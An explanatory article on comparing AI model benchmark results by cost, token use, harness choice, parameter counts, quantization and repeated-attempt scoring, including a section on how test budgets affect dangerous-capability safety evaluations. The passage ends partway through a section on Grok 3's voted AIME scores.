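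Models can use very different numbers of tokens to reach the same answer. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* tested models from mid-2025 on a small set of knowledge questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. On simple questions, such as the capital of Australia, the difference was up to tenfold, although every model answered correctly. On one competition problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268, and both got the right answer.

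Open-weight models do not necessarily reason at length, since gpt-oss-120b is open-weight and does not. A low price per token can mislead buyers. On the knowledge questions, the closed models' shorter reasoning often made up for their higher prices per token.

Cost in dollars combines price and token use, so it is the natural unit for anyone paying to use a model. It is less suitable for measuring technical progress, because a company can change its prices without changing the model. A model can also have several prices at once. At launch, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 at the standard rate, $15 for work that could wait and $75 for priority processing, though the benchmark score should be the same at all three prices. A chart of scores against cost therefore needs to state the date and service level of the prices it uses. If the tester also publishes the input and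 output token counts, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

The cost of running the model can be only part of the total cost. If an agent is trying to speed up a program, for example, METR would also count the cost of the experiments the agent runs.

Models can be compared by running time, which matters to someone waiting for an answer. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, using simulated timings. Astra was faster and scored higher, so this comparison involves no trade-off between speed and score. But running time also depends on the hardware, how busy the service is and how much the customer pays. For example, a fast mode in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, generates GPT-5.5's tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the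 price.

Running many copies of a model in parallel also saves time without saving computation. A system that tries a hundred approaches at once can look efficient when its score is plotted against minutes but inefficient when it is plotted against tokens.

### Brown's argument for curves

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, is a prominent advocate of replacing single scores with curves. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, he argues that a single number obscures both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, he describes how quickly running times have grown. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while the model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours. Current systems can run for days or weeks. The choice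 of compute budget made little difference when every model answered within seconds, but it can now change the result completely.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is a good illustration. The launch table gives these scores, among others:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 57.7% | 58.6% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 82.7% | – |
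| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 82.7% | 84.4% | 90.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 27.1% | 35.4% | 39.6% |
| GDPval (office work, wins or ties) | 83.0% | 84.9% | 82.3% |

GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI reports that it used fewer tokens on both programming benchmarks in this table. If GPT-5.4's score rises with its token budget, GPT-5.5's lead at an equal number of tokens is larger than 0.9 points. The lead at an equal price is harder to judge because OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.5. If a model's tokens cost twice as much, for example, it has to use fewer than half as many to be cheaper.

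GPT-5.5 Pro, which costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5, scores 5.7 points higher on BrowseComp and 4.2 points higher on FrontierMath Tier 4, but 2.6 points lower on GDPval. The launch table lists the two models side by side without indicating the difference in price.

### ARC Prize's charts of score and cost

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, already publishes results in the form Brown wants. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) insists that every benchmark report needs two axes, because a developer can buy extra accuracy with extra computation. "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science," it concludes. Some of its results on ARC-AGI-1 from that time show why:

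| System | Score | Cost per task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.037 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $0.366 | Yes |
| o4-mini, high | 58.7% | $0.406 | Yes |
| o3, high | 60.8% | $0.50 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 | No |
| o3-pro, high | 59.3% | $4.16 | No |
| o3-preview, low | 75.7% | $200 | Yes |

Ranked by score alone, o3-preview comes first by 15 points, but the chart shows that it cost 400 times as much as o3. o3-pro was a poor choice for these puzzles, since o3 scored slightly higher for about an eighth of the price. These systems are long out of date, but the same trade-off between score and cost appeared on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. According to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task.

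ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a model's reasoning levels as points joined by a line, so readers can see where extra thinking stops improving results. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices. When it leaves out a reasoning level, it explains why. Higher levels are more likely to be missing because their requests to the developer's service time out more often.

ARC Prize runs each test once, so a small difference between two points on a line in its charts may be due to chance. Its policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, and the leaderboard leaves out systems that cost more. The cap keeps the project affordable, but it removes the expensive end of the curve, where a surprising capability might first appear. ARC Prize seems to make exceptions, since its September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra cost $19,000 and $26,000.

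### The same setup for every model, or the best setup for each

Even when performance is plotted against cost, the curve depends on how the model is allowed to use its budget. A model can make good use of 10 million tokens in a harness that summarises old turns, but may fail much earlier in one that can't. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) therefore separates two kinds of comparison.

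In a *controlled comparison*, the tester holds the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses the same harness for every model, or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. If one model then scores higher, the tester can be more confident that the model made the difference. OpenAI gives the example of METR's time horizon estimates, which use a shared set of tasks and a few reusable harnesses. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, it retested models under the new setup instead of mixing old and new results.

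In a *strongest-setup comparison*, each model gets the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose for it. The argument for this is that a standard harness can lack a feature that a particular model needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the harness compacted its history. A controlled test that ran every model without compaction would have understated what GPT-5.5 can do.

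A dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, shows how much the two approaches can differ. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's low official scores. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's own harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations.

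ARC Prize now reports two kinds of result under separate labels. Its standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 with the adapter. Astra scored higher for less money with the adapter, so the standard harness clearly understates the performance customers can get from it.

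But the labels only help if people keep them. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW. Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not, so the comparison was neither controlled nor between the two models' strongest setups. When both use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

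The right comparison depends on what the reader plans to do. A company that wants to put a model into its own software learns more from a controlled test, especially if the harness resembles that software. Someone choosing between finished products, such as Codex and Claude Code, learns more from a test that runs each model in its own product at a similar price. But testing each model in its strongest setup may favor the one whose developer put the most work into the setup, since developers know their own models best. An outside tester rarely has the time to set up every model equally well.

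A shared harness can still favor some models over others. For coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own harness, Codex CLI, which is open source but may well work better with OpenAI's models than with its rivals'. Testing every model in several developers' harnesses would reveal such an advantage, but would require several times as many runs.

### Problems with curves

The most obvious objection to curves is their cost. Testing a model at five budgets takes more runs than testing it at one, and the largest budgets account for most of the expense. McFadyen and colleagues reduced the cost by deriving the whole curve from one set of long runs.

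That shortcut is valid only if a model works the same way whatever its budget. METR points out that a person with a week to finish a job plans it differently from a person with a day, and that a model told its limit might do the same. The first million tokens of a ten-million-token run would then be a poor guide to what the model could do with only a million. METR thinks testers should ideally tell the model its budget and how it will be scored, which would require separate runs for each point on the curve. Nobody seems to know how large the effect is in practice, so curves from a single set of long runs may understate what models can do on small budgets.

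Testers can also run out of money while a model's score is still rising with more computation. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on cybersecurity tasks. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. At GPT-5.5's input price, a billion-token attempt would cost at least $5,000. Most testers may be unable to afford to measure a "score at the plateau" on tasks like these.

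*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raises a different objection: models now use far more computation per task partly because they complete bigger tasks. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor does a job for $50 that would cost $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of the cost of human labour. A chart of dollars per task could give the impression that the successor does better only because more money is spent on it.

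Redwood therefore suggests measuring a model's cost as a fraction of the human cost. On a chart of task length against this fraction, a model that handles longer tasks at the same fraction moves straight up. A model that improves by spending a larger fraction also moves right, and that can't continue for long before people become cheaper. Redwood's charts use made-up data, and its view that most progress in 2025 was sustainable is a judgement rather than a measurement. The assumption behind that view has some support, however, since AISI found that token use rose no faster than human time in cybersecurity and software engineering.

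METR defines a similar ratio, the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the model's cost of reaching it. METR also proposes an *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person on the same budget. Models often do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so the horizon is the budget above which hiring a person becomes the better choice. Both measures require reliable data on how well people do on different budgets, which few benchmarks collect. They also suit large projects better than short exam questions.

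### Budgets in safety decisions

Several AI companies have promised extra precautions when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in cybersecurity but concluded that it had not reached the top level, "Critical". The test budget matters most when concluding that a model has not reached a level, because a failed test shows only that the budget and setup used weren't enough. When a model passes on a small budget, the tester can conclude that people with more money could do at least as much.

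A score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is a lower bound on what the model can do. This holds even for models that do worse at high effort, because a user who can afford high effort can still choose a lower setting. OpenAI recommends stating this explicitly in reports and describing the score as the result for one harness and budget, not as the model's ceiling.

OpenAI gives the example of a simulated attack on a computer network, run by AISI. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If this is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, a model that completed ten steps of the attack with the smaller budget could complete about sixteen with the larger one. Finishing The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens, so evaluators who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that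 no model could do it.

A serious attacker could easily afford budgets of this size. At GPT-5.5's list price, 100 million tokens would cost about $500 if nearly all of them were input. Brown says that safety tests typically spend less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. He also expects that a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year, which would give expensive tests some value as forecasts. For that to happen, prices would have to halve about every four weeks. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of solving hard mathematics problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. At one halving every three months, a capability that costs $1 million today would still cost about $62,000 after a year.

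A low success rate can also be less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $500, one success costs $10,000 on average. OpenAI recommends reporting this average cost per success alongside the success rate. The measure applies best to attacks that can be repeated without consequences, because failed attempts on a real network may alert the defenders.

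There is no obvious budget at which to stop. OpenAI warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a risk by assuming resources that the likely attackers don't have. A state with $10 million can also hire human experts, so the important comparison is between what it could achieve with and without the model. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. It is also working on ways to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs, and Brown wants safety tests to make such predictions too. But he concedes that the only sure way to know what a model will do after a month is to run it for a month.

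Google's upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, led to a public argument about safety testing in early 2026, which Zvi describes in the newsletter article *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, up from the 45.1% that Google had reported for the original with code execution. Google published no safety results at launch. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called it "nuts" to skip safety tests after such a jump in capability. Google replied that its safety framework did not require new tests for Deep Think, but that it had run some anyway and would share the results.

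Brown, whose employer competes with Google, thought the critics had missed the real problem. In his view, Google should have tested the underlying model with a lot of computation from the start, for example by spending $1,000 per problem in a very good harness. Anyone willing to build a suitable harness and pay for more computation could already go well beyond Deep Think, so if developers routinely tested models this way, releasing such a mode would change little.

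Zvi agreed only in part. He argued that if outsiders could easily build something as good as Deep Think, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way before releasing it. If they couldn't, Deep Think was a new capability and needed its own tests. He also thought that spending $1,000 usefully on one problem is hard to work out, so a product that does it automatically gives an unskilled attacker something new.

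Both were wrong about which model Deep Think used. It ran on the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so most of the jump probably came from the new model rather than from extra computation. A new model would have needed safety tests under either view. Google's later safety reports, as Zvi summarises them, found Deep Think no more dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for its higher cost. Adjusting for cost is reasonable when the threat is an ordinary criminal, but much less so when it is a state with $10 million to spend.

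## What does a model's size tell a reader?

A model's size is its number of *parameters*, the numerical values that training adjusts and that the model uses to calculate every token. Larger models need more computation per token, so a reader needs to know each model's size to compare how much computation two models used. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the parameter count, often in the model's name. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, for example, has 27 billion parameters.

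### Total and active parameters

Qwen3.6-27B is a *dense* model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model keeps most of its parameters in separate blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token. It has about 30 billion parameters in total, but only about 3 billion *active parameters*, those used for each token.

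The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may pick any expert for the next token and so all of them have to be in memory. The active count determines roughly how much computation each token takes. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore needs about as much memory as a dense model of 30 billion parameters, but about as much computation per token as one of 3 billion.

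A model's total parameter count is a fair guide to how many facts it knows, but a weaker guide to how well it reasons. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known museums. Among 41 open mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. On the science reasoning benchmark GPQA-Diamond, total size explained only 52% of the variation across 30 open models, and scores at any given size rose by about two points a month. A new small model can therefore beat an old large one at science problems and still know fewer facts.

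### Storing parameters at lower precision

Developers commonly release a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. At that size, 27 billion parameters need 54 GB, close to the 55.6 GB download that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) lists for the model in *Qwen3.6-27B*. *Quantization* makes a model smaller by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Willison ran a 16.8 GB, 4-bit version on his own computer.

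*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) measured how this rounding affects thinking models. The table shows the average score on six reasoning benchmarks and the change in reasoning length for two common quantization methods.

| Precision and method | Qwen3-4B score | Reasoning length | Qwen3-30B score | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
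| 4-bit, AWQ | 73.2% | +8% | 74.1% | +14% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.6% | +12% | 74.6% | +4% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 67.1% | +49% | 74.7% | +19% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 45.7% | +276% | 68.4% | +33% |

Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. But the small model's drop in score at 3 bits under AWQ is far too large to be chance. The extra reasoning can also cancel the speed expected from quantization. Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds on one set of puzzles at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits, even though 4-bit models generate each token faster.

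A team at Meta found that second-guessing is one reason for the longer reasoning (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*). One model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 85.6% to 47.0% on a mathematics benchmark when it was quantized to 3 bits. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the model had reached the right result and then abandoned it after second-guessing. A model with 14 billion parameters lost only four points on average under the same method.

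How much quantization lowers a model's scores depends on the method as well as the number of bits. *Right On Q* (2026) trains the quantized model on its own reasoning, and its 2-bit Qwen3-4B had a higher average score than Qwen3-8B quantized to 2 bits by any other method in the comparison. Someone who downloads a 4-bit version can probably treat the published scores as roughly right. At 3 bits or fewer, they need scores for that version.

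### Counting operations

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. If a model has *N* active parameters and writes *T* tokens, the total computation is about

*C ≈ 2 × N × T*.

A model with 100 billion active parameters that answers a question in 2,000 tokens performs about 2 × 10¹¹ × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A model with 10 billion active parameters that generates 40,000 thinking tokens performs about 2 × 10¹⁰ × 40,000 = 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, twice as many as the larger model.

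In practice the gap is probably wider, because the formula leaves out *attention*, the step in which the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Attention's share of the computation grows with the length of the text. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) calculated that share for three open models as about 2% at 512 tokens, 12% at 4,000 and more than half at 32,000, so the formula can miss much of the computation when a model reasons at length.

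The formula also fails for a *looped transformer*, which sends each token through the same layers several times, adding computation without adding parameters. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis placed one such model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, on the frontier of score against active parameters. That chart understates the computation a looped model needs.

### Accuracy and computation in 19 open models

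Prucs and colleagues used a fuller formula, which includes attention, to plot accuracy against computation for 19 open models with about 1 to 30 billion parameters. Each model had one attempt per question and could write until it filled its context window. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Total / active parameters | AIME 2025 | HMMT Feb 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
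| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 30B / 3B | 83.3% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 4B / 4B | 76.7% | 56.7% | 63.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, not thinking | 4B / 4B | 50.0% | 33.3% | 52.0% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 21B / 3.6B | 80.0% | 63.3% | 70.7% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 21B / 3.6B | 56.6% | 56.6% | 68.6% | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B / 27B | 26.7% | 13.3% | 49.0% | 88.2% | 91.4% |

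Size hardly matters on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems. On the AIME and HMMT competition problems, Qwen3-4B beats Gemma 3 27B even with thinking off, so the difference between those two must come largely from training. The two Qwen thinking models make a fairer comparison because they belong to the same series. The 30B model scores higher on all five benchmarks although it uses fewer parameters per token, which suggests that the inactive experts justify the memory they take up.

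In the plots, mixture-of-experts models generally give the best accuracy for a given amount of computation. Small dense models often match dense models of around 30 billion parameters by reasoning for longer, and some do so with less computation in total. Scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 level off below 10¹⁶ operations per question, while scores on AIME and GPQA-Diamond keep rising with considerably more computation. Nearly all the models used more computation on questions they got wrong than on those they got right.

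The shared setup didn't suit every model. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 50.0% on AIME, compared with the 76.3% its developer reports, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with its developer's 68.9%. Because these gaps are so large, an individual model's position in the plots is less reliable than the general pattern.

### How far thinking can replace training

A user can sometimes make up for a weaker model by letting it think for longer. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to perform as well. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a simpler version of their hypothesis, in which doubling either kind of compute makes up for halving the other.

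A later estimate uses benchmark data from thinking models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined whether an international limit on training compute would still work if developers could compensate with more inference. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many tokens, but the two figures give a ratio of only about 14. The ratio of inference compute is probably lower still, since models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use less compute per token. The estimate is also rough because the models come from different developers and dates.

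Generating more tokens stops making up for a model's smaller size once its score levels off, and it helps less on hard tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget that Ruiloba Portilla compared. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On the customer-service test tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more per token, perhaps because it was capable of solving the tasks.

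*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model in which a system generates several answers and a scorer picks the best. In that model, generating more answers improves results more than training on more data only if the scorer is good and the task is easy enough.

Thinking also can't supply a fact the model never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking and found that thinking raised scores on the factual questions by an average of 2.3 points, with no gain on the most obscure ones.

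### Claims to beat a model ten times larger

Announcements of open-weight models often claim that a model beats or matches a much larger one. Such a claim can be true by one count and false by the other:

| New model (total / active) | Rival (total / active) | Rival's size by total | Rival's size by active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27B / 27B) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (397B / 17B) | 15 times as large | 0.6 times as large |
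| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35B / 3B) | Qwen3.5-27B (27B / 27B) | 0.8 times as large | 9 times as large |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35B / 3B) | Gemma 4 31B (31B / 31B) | 0.9 times as large | 10 times as large |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9B / 9B) | gpt-oss-120b (117B / 5.1B) | 13 times as large | 0.6 times as large |

Alibaba chose to compare Qwen3.6-27B with its own previous flagship. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*, the new model scored 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is small enough to be chance. The new model needs less memory than the older one, which is an 807 GB download, but it does about 60% more computation per token.

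For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same series, Alibaba Cloud compared sizes by active parameters instead of total parameters. It described the 27B and 31B rivals as "much larger dense models", although both have fewer total parameters than the new model. The new model needs less computation than these rivals but more memory at the same precision.

*Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* claims that a small Qwen3.5 model outperforms an OpenAI model ten times its size. The claim probably refers to the comparison in the last row of the table. If so, the larger model uses less computation per token than the smaller one.

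Google's *Gemma 4* says that the new models outcompete others "20x its size". The claim is based on Arena, a chat leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer, so it is little evidence of ability in mathematics or programming. Twenty times 31 billion parameters is 620 billion, and the best-known open models above that size, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.5, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If only these active parameters were counted, the factor of 20 would mostly disappear.

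The thinking mode can matter even more than how size is counted. Google's release table, which appears in The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*, compares thinking versions of Gemma 4 with the older Gemma 3 27B, which has no thinking mode. The smallest new model, E2B, scores 37.5% on AIME 2026, where long reasoning helps most, against 20.8% for the older model. On a multilingual version of MMLU, where stored knowledge matters, E2B scores 60.0% and the older model 67.6%.

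The E in the model name E2B stands for "effective", as Willison's *Gemma 4* (2026) notes. Google's label of 2 billion parameters doesn't include the model's extra tables of values for each token in its vocabulary.

### Estimating the size of closed models

Developers of closed models almost never publish parameter counts, so nobody else can check a claim that an open model matches a closed one many times larger. Outsiders have tried several ways to estimate the counts.

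The usual way to estimate a model's size is to work backwards from its price and speed. Li puts the error at a factor of two or more, because price and speed also depend on the hardware, the number of customers served at once and the developer's profit margin.

Li's own method estimates a closed model's size from its score on factual questions. Across 93 open models of known size, the score rose about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters, and Li applies the same trend to closed models. A five-point change in the score doubles or halves the estimate, so the result depends heavily on small decisions about scoring.

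The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the code had set negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had done most of the work in about four days. Li also conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and listed other reasonable choices that gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

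The revised paper's best guess is that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even these ranges can mislead. The estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer models declining to answer more often.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested how well models predict the next word in famous texts such as *Hamlet* and the Bible. Larger models remember more of them. The method gives only a lower bound, and for 16 open mixture-of-experts models that bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For closed models, the two methods rarely contradict each other, but together they narrow things down very little:

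| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's best guess | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion |

A third approach estimates a model's size from response times and the probability that the service reports for each token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 32 open models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. For those above 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by 53% on average. The method also takes more than 200 billion tokens per model, which would cost at least $1 million at GPT-5.5's list price.

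All three methods estimate the total parameter count. Without the active count, a reader can't work out how much computation a closed model uses per token. Training compute is just as hard to determine for closed models. Epoch AI lists an estimate for gpt-oss-120b and many other open models, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative".

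### When size is the right basis

Size matters most to people who run a model on their own hardware. The total parameter count and the precision determine whether the model fits in memory with room for the text it is processing. The number of active parameters largely determines how fast it generates text. On a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory, the 16.8 GB version of Qwen3.6-27B fits and the full 55.6 GB version doesn't, so the useful comparison is between models that fit, each at the precision the owner would use.

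Someone who uses a model through an online service never has to load it, so cost per task or waiting time is a more useful comparison for them than size.

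## How do repeated attempts, voting and chance change a score?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Testers who ask each question several times can score the answers in different ways, and the results for the same model can be tens of points apart. Even when two testers use the same method, part of the difference between their scores is due to chance.

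### Four ways to score repeated attempts

The single-attempt score, *pass@1*, becomes steadier when testers average it over several runs, but averaging doesn't tend to raise or lower it.

For *pass@k*, which needs only one success in *k* attempts, making exactly *k* attempts at each task would leave a lot to luck. Testers therefore usually make a larger number, *n*, and work out how often a random choice of *k* of them would include a success. If *c* of the *n* attempts succeeded, the standard estimate for that task is

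*pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)*,

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. With three successes in ten attempts and *k* = 5, it is 21/252, so the estimate is 91.7%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true value. Treating the observed 30% success rate as exact and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83.2% gives an estimate that is too low on average.

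The standard formula needs at least *k* attempts per task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a method that can use fewer by first estimating how success rates are spread across all the tasks. In one test, the method used ten attempts per task to predict how often a model would succeed in all of 60 attempts. Its average error was about 5 points, against 12 for the shortcut. But the shortcut did better on two of the three datasets when *k* was no larger than the number of attempts.

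*Consensus voting* (cons@k or maj@k) scores the most common of *k* answers. In *best-of-n*, a selector, such as a second model, picks which of *n* answers to score. A best-of-n score can't exceed pass@n, because the selector can pick a right answer only if there is one.

Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a model's attempts are independent and right 60% of the time. At least three of five attempts are right with probability

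10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68.3%.

The probability that all five attempts are wrong is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The table also covers a model that is right 40% of the time. When at least one answer is right, the selector in the third row picks a right one 90% of the time.

| Rule | Right 60% of the time | Right 40% of the time | What a user needs for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 60.0% | 40.0% | One answer |
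| Majority of five | 68.3% | 31.7% | Five answers short enough to match exactly |
| Best of five | 89.1% | 83.0% | Five answers and the same selector |
| Any of five (pass@5) | 99.0% | 92.2% | Five answers and a sure way to recognise a right one |

Voting picks whichever answer the model gives more often, so it lowers the score of a model that is usually wrong. More votes strengthen the effect. With 65 votes, the first model would score about 95% and the second about 5%.

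When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the attempts. A model that solves a competition problem 40% of the time, and whose wrong answers are spread over many different numbers, will nearly always win a large vote. Voting doesn't work for essays or programs, because two attempts almost never match.

pass@k is often the hardest score to reproduce in practice, because the tester has an answer key and the user doesn't. A programmer with good automatic tests can keep trying until a program passes them, but a patient with five different diagnoses can't tell which one is right. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k can also be nearly meaningless. Random guessing among the four options in GPQA-Diamond would score 25% with one attempt and 76% with five.

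A real benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. If a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, it averages 60%, and taking the majority answer from five attempts raises its score only to 63%. On SRE-Bench, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, four attempts would have solved 96%, so it must have had little or no chance on many of the tasks it failed.

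Scores tend to keep rising with more attempts. Bradley Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that each tenfold increase in attempts often adds about the same number of percentage points to the share of problems solved at least once. The pattern held across a roughly ten-thousandfold increase in attempts, so a pass@k score means little unless the tester states *k*.

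### Grok 3 and Claude in 2025

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart that placed Grok's voted scores beside rivals' single-attempt scores. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports 93.3% on that year's AIME mathematics competition, labeled "cons@64", which means a vote among 64 answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives Grok 3's score without the vote as 77.3%, 16 points lower. According to the same article, the smaller Grok 3 mini's 90.8% also came from such a vote, and both models seemed to beat OpenAI's.

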